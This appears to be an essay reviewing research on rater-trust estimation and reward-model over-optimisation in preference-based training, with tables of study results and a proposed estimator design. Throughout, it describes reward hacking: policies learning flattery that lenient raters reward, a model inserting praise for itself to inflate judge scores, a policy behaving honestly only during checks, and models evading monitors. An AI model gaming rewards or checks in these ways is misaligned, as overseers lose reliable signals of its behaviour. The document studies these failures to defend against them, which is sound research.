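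A random starting direction would explain a rate near 50%, but not a majority of reversals. A likely reason for the majority is that raw trust starts at only 0.01. A random reward makes every rater's answers look like noise, which pushes their trust towards zero. A large enough step takes it below zero. When every trust value is negative, the reward learns the reverse of the raters' answers. This would also explain why larger starting differences did more harm. With three reliable raters and one random one, the success rate stayed at 100% when the typical starting difference was 0.5 or less, but fell to 13% at 1.4 and to zero at 6.

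Hosseini and colleagues then tried all 66 mixtures of ten raters, each reliable, random or adversarial. With the stabilised start, training found the right orientation about 99% of the time when reliable raters outnumbered adversaries. It did little better than chance when the numbers were equal, and usually learned the reversed reward when adversaries outnumbered reliable raters. Random raters mattered little because their votes tend to cancel out. With the standard start, training found the right orientation only about 57% of the time on average, even when reliable raters outnumbered adversaries.

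Dawid–Skene has the same majority problem, but here a few checks could solve part of it. Suppose the reward ranks 80% of a set of checks correctly when its orientation is right, and therefore 20% when it is reversed. The majority result on 11 such checks would identify the right orientation about 99% of the time, even if most raters were adversaries. If the reward was reversed, the developer could then flip it and all the trust values together. Hosseini and colleagues leave using such external anchors to future work.

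Checks of this kind wouldn't correct a lenient majority, because reversing everything would spoil the reward for the ordinary replies that lenient raters judge well. The right trust value for such raters is positive for some questions and negative for others. In a related test, Hosseini and colleagues simulated a rater who gave adversarial answers a quarter of the time. Trust in that rater settled slightly above zero, so the wrong answers still counted as weak evidence that they were correct.

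### Tests with a policy in the loop

Hosseini and colleagues next used the method to train policies on simulated robot tasks. They built it on PEBBLE, an existing method that trusts every rater equally. They also compared it with RIME, which reduces the influence of comparisons that look wrong, and MCP, which mixes comparisons to limit the damage from wrong ones. Three of the four tasks used four simulated raters, three of them reliable.

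In one task, a robot arm must sweep an object into a hole. When the fourth rater was an adversary, PEBBLE and MCP almost never succeeded. TriTrust-PBRL succeeded about 85% of the time and RIME about half as often, while a policy trained on the true reward reached 100%. In a running task, TriTrust-PBRL scored about 800, and the best of the other methods scored 570. It also clearly outperformed PEBBLE at opening a door. The differences were smaller when the fourth rater answered at random.

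The fourth task, walking, used five raters and varied how many comparisons they provided. A consistent adversary was sometimes more useful than a random rater. With two reliable raters, two random raters and only 500 comparisons, the policy scored 533 when the fifth rater was an adversary and 263 when the fifth was random. The advantage disappeared by 3,000 comparisons, and it appeared in only three of the four pairs of rater mixtures where it could be tested.

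Hosseini and colleagues acknowledge that RIME and MCP were not designed for raters who are always wrong. A fairer comparison is with a method that kept the shared reward but gave each rater a Dawid–Skene-style probability of reporting the right answer, which can also represent an adversary. On the walking task, this method levelled off at about 850 and later dropped to roughly 700, while TriTrust-PBRL stayed at about 950.

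In all the main comparisons, reliable raters outnumbered adversaries, the condition under which earlier tests had shown that the method works. The simulated raters also had fixed habits that the policy couldn't change, so the experiments don't cover the ways a chatbot might mislead or influence people.

The mathematical guarantee doesn't fully apply to these experiments either. Hosseini and colleagues prove that if the raters' comparisons overlap enough, the data determine the reward and the trust values, apart from the scale and sign of both and a constant added to the reward. But in the robot tasks, each rater judged different pairs. Only the shared reward model linked their answers, so each rater's trust value depended on how well that model had generalised from other raters' comparisons.

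### What a stop-gradient leaves in place

Two losses joined by stop-gradients are still connected, though a developer might describe them as separate training processes. A stop-gradient blocks only a derivative, which prevents updates from changing the reward in order to make a rater look better. The trust loss still uses the current value of the reward, so a different reward gives different trust values, as in the table for A and B. Removing the stop-gradient would not change any number in that table.

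In *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, Treutlein and Hudson analyse a similar situation, in which an AI system's predictions affect what they predict. Suppose the system announces a probability p that a bank will fail, and savers react, so that the actual probability becomes 3p² − 2p³. A prediction of 0.6 makes the actual probability about 0.65, and a prediction of 0.4 makes it about 0.35. With a stop-gradient, training moves the prediction towards the actual probability without accounting for the prediction's effect on that probability.

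A run that starts at 0.6 therefore ends up predicting certain failure, and one that starts at 0.4 ends up predicting certain survival. Both final predictions are correct. Treutlein and Hudson call such self-consistent predictions *fixed points* and show that, with a stop-gradient, training can settle only at a fixed point. Which one it reaches depends on the starting point and the details of the procedure.

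The two orientations of the reward in TriTrust-PBRL are like these two predictions. In each, the trust values and the reward are right given the other. Training can't improve on either solution by changing only the trust values or only the reward, so a low loss doesn't show which one it has found.

Treutlein and Hudson still prefer systems with a stop-gradient, other things being equal, because such systems report their real beliefs and don't choose the fixed point that benefits them most. They consider a system safest if it predicts only things it cannot influence. For a trust estimator, that would mean comparing raters' judgments with answers that depend on neither the reward model nor the policy.

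A stop-gradient has even less effect on reinforcement learning. A policy usually learns by trying actions and repeating those that earn high rewards, so training doesn't need a derivative through the trust weights. Training can reinforce answering honestly until trust shifts to B and flattering afterwards if an episode includes several answers, the trust weights change between them, and the policy gets credit for the total reward. A stop-gradient on the weights would not prevent this. Treutlein and Hudson make the corresponding point about predictions trained with policy gradients.

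In the robot experiments, the policy also produces the behaviours that raters compare, so it affects the evidence that raises or lowers the raters' trust weights. No stop-gradient in the two losses blocks this influence.

A developer can measure how much the trust values depend on the reward model by training several reward models from different starting points on the same rater answers, then calculating the trust values under each. Large differences would show that the values depend heavily on the model. Small differences would be less informative, since every model might have learned the same mistake from the same majority of raters.

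### Trust from the learner's own stability

*Learning to Trust Experience* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for estimating reliability without comparing the feedback with anything outside the learner. The method assumes that reliable feedback makes learning more coherent. It judges pieces of experience rather than raters, but a developer could apply the same idea to raters.

The method tracks how much the policy changes between updates, whether it keeps favouring the same action in a given situation, and how much its uncertainty fluctuates. Every 1,000 steps, a statistical procedure sorts these measurements into a stable cluster and an unstable one. An experience's trust weight is the probability that it belongs to the stable cluster, and this weight scales the experience's effect on learning. Zhang and colleagues want the estimates to change more slowly than the policy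 but not to be "decoupled" from it. They treat using internal evidence as a design principle because their method is for cases where nobody can label feedback as reliable or unreliable.

They tested it on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, by replacing the true reward with a random number 30% of the time. Average performance over five runs rose from 805 to 854, a small gain compared with the spread between runs. The worst result improved from 383 to 634. When the corruption occurred only in certain situations, the average rose from 1,054 to 1,914.

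This method handles random corruption more easily, because random corruption pulls the policy in different directions and makes learning less stable. A lenient rater who always prefers flattery would pull the policy steadily in one direction. The policy would change smoothly and keep choosing the same kind of answer, and the method would treat both as signs of reliable feedback. A careful rater who arrived later and objected would disturb the policy, and might be trusted less for that reason.

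One result appears to count against this worry. When Zhang and colleagues reversed the reward for the first 30% of training, making it consistent but wrong, trust fell during that period and recovered afterwards. But policies also tend to change quickly early in training when the reward is correct, which may explain part of the fall. Comparing this run with one that had correct rewards throughout would show how much the reversal contributed.

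In their other experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained an image classifier with two kinds of wrong label, such as 8 for a handwritten 3, during the first 30% of training. After the labels became correct, accuracy recovered to about 98%, but the classifier's uncertainty stayed low. They interpret this as a lasting effect of the early errors. But a classifier that is right 98% of the time should have low uncertainty, so this may only mean that it had learned the task. The classifier had also become more confident while the labels were wrong, so its confidence alone did not reveal the errors.

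Zhang and colleagues do not claim that the method works against feedback designed to deceive it, and say that in that case a learner's internal behaviour may carry no usable information. A policy that shapes its own feedback could cause the same problem without any deception. If it kept repeating an answer that pleases a lenient rater, it would produce both the high scores and the stability that makes those scores look trustworthy.

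## When the trust estimator and the policy share a model or keep being retrained

A developer can avoid using the policy as its own standard by giving the trust estimator a separate objective and testing raters against known answers. But the estimator can still be tied to the policy in other ways. If the developer keeps retraining the estimator, it learns from the policy's outputs. If the two share a network, training the network for one task changes how it does the other. If they are separate models with similar training histories, they may make the same mistakes.

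Most of the evidence is about reward models, *judges* (models that rate answers) and *verifiers* (models or programs that decide whether an answer is correct), not trust estimators. Results on outdated reward models apply fairly well to trust estimators, because trust weights are part of the reward and can go out of date in the same way. Results on correlated errors apply whenever the raters are models or a model supplies the answers to the checks. Results on shared networks matter only if the estimator is a neural network rather than a table of error rates like Dawid and Skene's.

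### Why frozen estimates go out of date

Freezing the estimator before training keeps the policy from influencing it, but also gives the policy a fixed target whose errors it can find. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect for reward models. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, then optimised a policy against each of them. The smaller model's score kept rising while the true score rose and then fell, a pattern called *reward model over-optimisation*.

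Gao and colleagues measured how far the policy had moved by d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. When they picked the best of n answers, the true score followed the curve

R = d(α − βd)

Here α sets the early rate of improvement and β sets how quickly errors reduce it. The true score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning the curve was R = d(α − β log d), which falls more slowly and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak. More data and larger reward models reduced the fall in the true score. A larger policy gained less from training but over-optimised about as much. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) cites a similar rise and fall in methods that train on preferences without a reward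 model.

Ordinary random noise doesn't explain the fall. If the smaller model's score were the true value plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance as the true value, half of every increase in the score would be real, so progress would slow but not reverse.

Errors that follow a pattern do more harm than scattered ones. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes an experiment with 64 prompts and a verifier that accepted exactly one wrong answer on each. The experiment varied how many prompts shared the same wrong answer while keeping the overall error rate fixed. Training suppressed wrong answers that the verifier accepted on only a few prompts, because it penalised them on the others, and amplified those it accepted on many. The effect disappeared when each prompt had its own copy of the model. By the same reasoning, a rater who always prefers flattery is more dangerous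 than one who makes scattered mistakes, because flattery is a single habit that is rewarded on many prompts.

A frozen reward model also has to score answers unlike those it was trained on. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that if the reward model cannot represent people's preferences exactly, this mismatch can prevent training from reaching the best policy, even with unlimited data.

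A single reliability score per rater has this weakness. Suppose a rater is right about 95% of ordinary answers and 40% of persuasive but false ones. If the persuasive false answers make up 2% of the total when the developer tests the rater, the rater's accuracy is about 94%. If training raises their share to half, the rater's accuracy drops to 67.5%, but a frozen estimate stays at 94%. Separate scores for the two kinds of answer would stay correct, provided the developer knew to separate them.

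### Refreshing at intervals

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested whether replacing the reward model from time to time solves the problem. In each of four rounds, the current policy wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts, and a large reward model, used in place of human raters, chose the better answer in each pair. The researchers then trained a new, smaller reward model on these choices and optimised a policy against it.

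In the first round, the true score dropped below zero once the policy had moved far enough from its starting point, but in the fourth it stayed positive at such distances. The gains shrank after three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after four.

Training each reward model on the choices from every round worked much better than using only the latest ones. Restarting the policy from its original version each round also worked much better than continuing from the previous round's version. When the researchers continued from the previous version, the policy's average true score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds, even though the reward model was new each time. A developer who corrects the trust weights may also have to go back to an earlier policy, because better weights will not necessarily undo behavior the policy learned under bad ones.

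Wolf and colleagues used small models. Their simulated rater was right by definition, so each refresh brought in correct data. If lenient raters supply the new judgements, a refresh can bring in more of their mistakes. For a trust estimator, the equivalent of correct data is a new set of checks.

### Updating at every step

*Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compared a frozen reward model with one updated at every training step. The policy's task was to solve mathematics problems, and the reward model, a separate network, received each solution along with the known answer.

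| Reward | Qwen policy, accuracy on MATH500 | Llama policy, average accuracy on five tests |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54.6% | 38.5% |
| Frozen reward model | 29.7% | 24.8% |
| Reward model updated at every step | 58.1% | 42.7% |
| Rule-based program alone | 57.6% | 42.2% |

With the frozen model, Qwen's accuracy collapsed after about 120 steps as its reward jumped to nearly 1, the maximum. With updates, the reward stayed around 0.5.

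The reward model's updates used answers that the policy had written, but a fixed program, Math-Verify, checked which were correct. Math-Verify rejects many correct answers because of their format. In a test, it accepted only 63% of the correct answers, but 96% of those it accepted were correct. For each update, Math-Verify identified a correct answer, and a second model altered it to reach a wrong result. The update then trained the reward model to score the original higher than the altered version. The reward model's accuracy on a separate test stayed close to 90% throughout.

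Much of the benefit probably came from the fixed program, because the policy could not change its verdicts. Rewarding the policy with those verdicts alone worked almost as well. The comparison therefore shows that a reward model that keeps being updated can be safer than a frozen one when something outside the loop corrects it. Hong and colleagues didn't test whether updating at every step beats refreshing at intervals.

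Other systems use known answers to keep a changing judge accurate. *RL Tango* (2025) alternates between training a generator and training a verifier, and rewards the verifier for matching the known result. In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026), the verifier stays frozen and gives the generator feedback between attempts, but the reward depends on whether the final answer matches the known one. The generator's first-attempt success rate rose by roughly 30% in relative terms. The frozen judge did no harm here because the policy earned no reward for getting a favourable judgment from it.

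Known answers can also help when they cover only part of the reward. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a model trained to predict how a computer environment would respond to an agent's actions. The model learned to raise the judge's scores by inserting praise for its own predictions. Its developers countered this by basing a fraction of the reward on a rule-based check and keeping the model's reasoning out of the judge's input.

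As tasks get harder, there are eventually no known answers to check against. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) reports strong results from alternating between improving a verifier of mathematical proofs and using it to improve the model that writes them. For proofs that are hard to check, its developers put more computation into verification and use the results as new training labels, without human annotation. A second level of checking reduces how often the verifier reports errors that don't exist. But when labels are produced this way, a mistake shared by all the verification attempts would become a training label.

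Of these designs, the one in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) is closest to a trust estimator. It trains a judge model that writes critiques, and a second model scores them. Because the judge's critiques change during training, each round first updates the second model on one dataset, then uses it to score critiques on the rest of the data. A trust estimator could follow the same order by learning from fresh checks before it sets weights for ordinary work.

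### One network as judge and policy

A developer can save computation by using one network to write answers and judge them, with a different prompt for each job. But both jobs then depend on the same *parameters*, the numbers that training adjusts, so training can raise the reward either by improving the answers or by changing how the network judges them.

Suppose a network judges its own answers and receives a reward of 1 for each one it approves and 0 for the rest. Half of its answers are good, and it approves 90% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones, so its average reward is 0.6. That average rises to 0.75 if the network learns to write good answers three quarters of the time, but also if it writes no better and starts approving 60% of the bad ones. Training for reward alone does not favor the real improvement. With a separate, fixed judge, only a change in the answers can raise the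 reward.

A stop-gradient would prevent training from directly optimizing the judge to be more generous, but the judge and the policy would still share parameters. An update that makes one kind of answer more likely can therefore also change how the network judges that kind of answer.

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, argued for combining the roles because a frozen reward model cannot improve during training. They had Llama 2 70B judge its own answers over three rounds, and both its answers and its judgements improved. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), this design did too little to improve the judge, so a later method called Meta-Rewarding also had the model evaluate its own judgements.

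More recent work shows how the arrangement can fail. In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) trained Command R7B, a small language model, to follow instructions such as "use exactly three bullet points". A verifier answered yes or no for each requirement on a checklist. The researchers then measured the policy's true performance on IFEval, a benchmark whose instructions a program can check.

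| Verifier used in training | Training steps | IFEval score |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 0 | 73.9% |
| Same network, without safeguards | 400 | 55.1% |
| Same network, with safeguards | 100 | 77.0% |
| Starting policy as a separate verifier | 200 | 73.8% |
| Separate 20-billion-parameter model | 200 | 82.4% |
| Separate 120-billion-parameter model | 200 | 84.0% |
| Rule-based program | 200 | 87.2% |

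Without safeguards, the shared network came to vote yes on almost everything, so its reward rose as its answers got worse. The safeguards included training the verifier on examples with known labels, adding recent answers from the policy, taking eight votes on each requirement, and penalising yes votes on answers that failed overall.

A separate copy of the starting policy avoided the collapse but did not improve the policy. The stronger verifiers produced much larger gains. Separation protects the reward from one kind of corruption, but the verifier also has to be good enough to improve the policy. The scores don't isolate the effect of sharing a network, because the separate verifiers that worked were also larger and the runs differed in length.

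Sharing a model can also help. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *URPO*, trained a single 7-billion-parameter model to answer and to judge, using preference data and problems with verifiable answers. It scored 44.8 on AlpacaEval, against 42.2 for a policy trained with a separate reward model. It also judged better than the separate reward model, scoring 85.2 against 83.6 on RewardBench. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that rewarding a model only for checking answers made it about as good at producing them as ordinary training did, so what a network learns in one role can carry over to the other.

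No study here put a policy and a trust estimator in one network. But training that made such a network more likely to flatter could plausibly also make it less likely to count a rater's approval of flattery as an error. Giving the estimator its own objective would not prevent this, because the change would come from training on the policy's objective.

The risk grows when nothing outside the network corrects it. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), a model earned reward for giving the same answer as the majority of its own attempts. The model improved at first, but then its reward suddenly jumped and its accuracy on new problems collapsed. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) compared several rewards based on a model's own confidence or consistency and found that all eventually failed, whatever the settings. Majority voting degraded slowly. Rewarding probable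 answers made answers too short, and rewarding low uncertainty made them repetitive.

### Separate networks with the same mistakes

Putting the judge in a separate network keeps updates to the policy from changing it, but the policy may still learn errors that both networks accept. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had small Qwen3 models answer school mathematics problems, judge their own answers without seeing the correct ones, and learn from the verdicts. The answers omitted written reasoning, which kept accuracy low. Over two rounds, the share of answers that the main model approved rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%.

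Zhou then showed the answers to other models that had played no part in the training.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the model itself | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma all accept | 44% | 55% |

If the last three judges had erred independently after training, all three would have accepted about 47% of the wrong answers. Training the policy directly against the combined verdict did not help. In a control run that rewarded correct answers instead, the judge's approval rate did not rise faster than accuracy.

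The gap between approval and accuracy can't exceed the share of wrong answers, so it was much smaller when a model got most problems right. The gap was about 9 to 13 percentage points when the models wrote out their reasoning. The large gap is therefore a reason for caution on tasks where a policy often fails, but it isn't typical of all training.

As a remedy, Zhou made the judge commit to its own answer before considering the policy's. The judge then accepted only 1.2% of wrong answers, compared with 71.9% when it was only told to recompute the solution. A judge that works independently and requires an exact match can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake. If it solves 93% of the problems, it can accept at most 7% of the wrong answers.

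People who write checks can follow the same rule by deciding on the right answer before they see the policy's reply or any rater's score. This is easy for a dosage or a sum but harder for an open question with many good replies.

### Two judges who are each wrong 10% of the time

Suppose two judges decide whether answers are good or bad, and each is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of ρ, the chance that both are wrong is 0.01 + 0.09ρ.

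| Correlation between errors | Both judges wrong | Chance that one is wrong if the other is |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 28% |
| 0.35 | About 4.2% | About 42% |
| 0.8 | 8.2% | 82% |
| 1 | 10% | 100% |

Correlated errors can also distort trust weights. Suppose one model supplies the reference answers for the checks, and that model and two raters are each wrong 10% of the time. One rater's errors are independent of the model's, so it agrees with the model on 82% of the checks. The other rater is a related model whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 with the first model's, so it agrees on about 96%. An estimator that uses these checks would give the related rater a much higher trust weight, although the two raters are equally accurate.

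Measured correlations are often large enough to matter. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, ten open models acting as judges were worth only 3.51 independent ones. The usual formula is that n judges with an average correlation of ρ are worth n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges, which implies a correlation of about 0.2 here. With that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about five. Differences in model family, prompt style and training seed did not eliminate the shared errors.

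The judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* came from seven model families, and adding judges beyond the fifth brought almost no benefit. According to the study, no weighting scheme can get a third independent vote from such a panel. Trust weights can still help by favouring the most accurate judge, but they can't add information that none of the judges has.

Choosing a model from another developer should reduce the overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Models from the same developer or with the same base architecture agreed more often. More accurate models did too, so a developer who picks the best available judge may get one whose mistakes resemble those of a strong policy.

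*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found even higher correlations, from 0.74 to 0.82, between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Correlations for human forecasters usually range from 0.1 to 0.3. These numbers may not apply to judging answers, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecast wrong at once.

### Preference for related models

A model judge may also favour its own answers or those of related models. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers too generously, and that GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models in their family. Llama and Mistral judges showed no family preference, and Llama 3 8B scored its own answers more harshly. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested models that handle both images and text. All showed some preference for their own output,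 and nine of 12 pairings within the Qwen family showed a preference for the related model.

A judge that gives its own answers higher scores isn't necessarily biased, because those answers may be better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) allows for this by comparing the judge's scores with reference judgements of the same answers. A judge may also favour models outside its own family. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that judges favour models that work in similar ways and tend to favour text to which they assign higher probability.

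If the estimator measures raters' accuracy against the judge's scores, even a constant bonus for the policy's answers distorts the trust weights. When the judge's scores are too high by b, any rater whose scores are too high by less than 2b will look more accurate than a perfect rater. *Play Favorites* found biases of around 0.02. At that size, the estimator would give more weight to a rater who adds 0.03 to every score than to one who is exactly right.

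### A separate estimator with a fixed schedule

These results favour a design that keeps the estimator apart from the policy but tests raters on recent answers. A developer could run it as follows:

1. Before training, choose an estimator that shares no parameters with the policy and, if it is a language model, comes from a different developer and base model.
2. Train the policy for a set number of steps with fixed trust weights.
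3. Pause, and have the estimator draw prompts at random from a pool that the policy didn't write. Collect answers from the current policy and from older models.
4. Have people or programs outside the training run establish the right judgements, without seeing the raters' scores.
5. Mix these checks into the raters' ordinary work, and calculate new weights from both the new checks and the old ones.
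6. If the weights change a lot, resume from an earlier version of the policy.

The policy could still protect a lenient rater by answering honestly during the pause. The developer can prevent much of this by fixing the share of checks that involve flattery and using examples from older models when the current policy produces none. Such a quota only covers known kinds of error, so the developer also needs people to look for new ones.

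The developer should set the refresh schedule in advance. If a fall in users' ratings triggered each refresh, the policy could postpone the refresh by keeping users pleased. A fixed schedule leaves the weights out of date between refreshes, and the interval can easily be too long. In Hong and colleagues' experiment, a refresh every 500 steps would have come well after the collapse. A sudden jump in reward could still justify stopping the run, as long as nobody changes the weights outside the schedule.

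A separate estimator needs its own memory and computation, and it loses any benefit of learning both jobs together, such as the one Lu and colleagues found with a combined model. A model with a different origin may also be less accurate, and Dash and colleagues' results suggest that the harm from a weak judge can outweigh the benefit of separation. A simple statistical estimator avoids these problems, but its checks still need correct answers, and a language model that writes those answers can reintroduce the shared errors.

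The checks are probably the largest expense. With 100 raters, five refreshes and 20 new checks per rater at each refresh, raters would make 10,000 judgements on checks, and experts would have to determine the correct answers. Each rater would have answered 100 checks by the end, but the older results make the estimator slower to respond when a rater changes, so the developer should also look at recent results separately. Going back to an earlier policy wastes some of the training.

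The developer also needs some checks on the policy that affect neither its reward nor the trust estimates. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) warns that a rising internal reward can hide cooperation between a generator and its verifier. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) recommends tracking disagreement among verifiers, looking for answers with unusually high rewards but weak independent support, and testing the policy with measures other than its own reward model. Researchers have also found that models can learn to evade the monitors used to train them. Once a developer uses the results of the separate checks to adjust the weights, those checks become part of training and need replacing.
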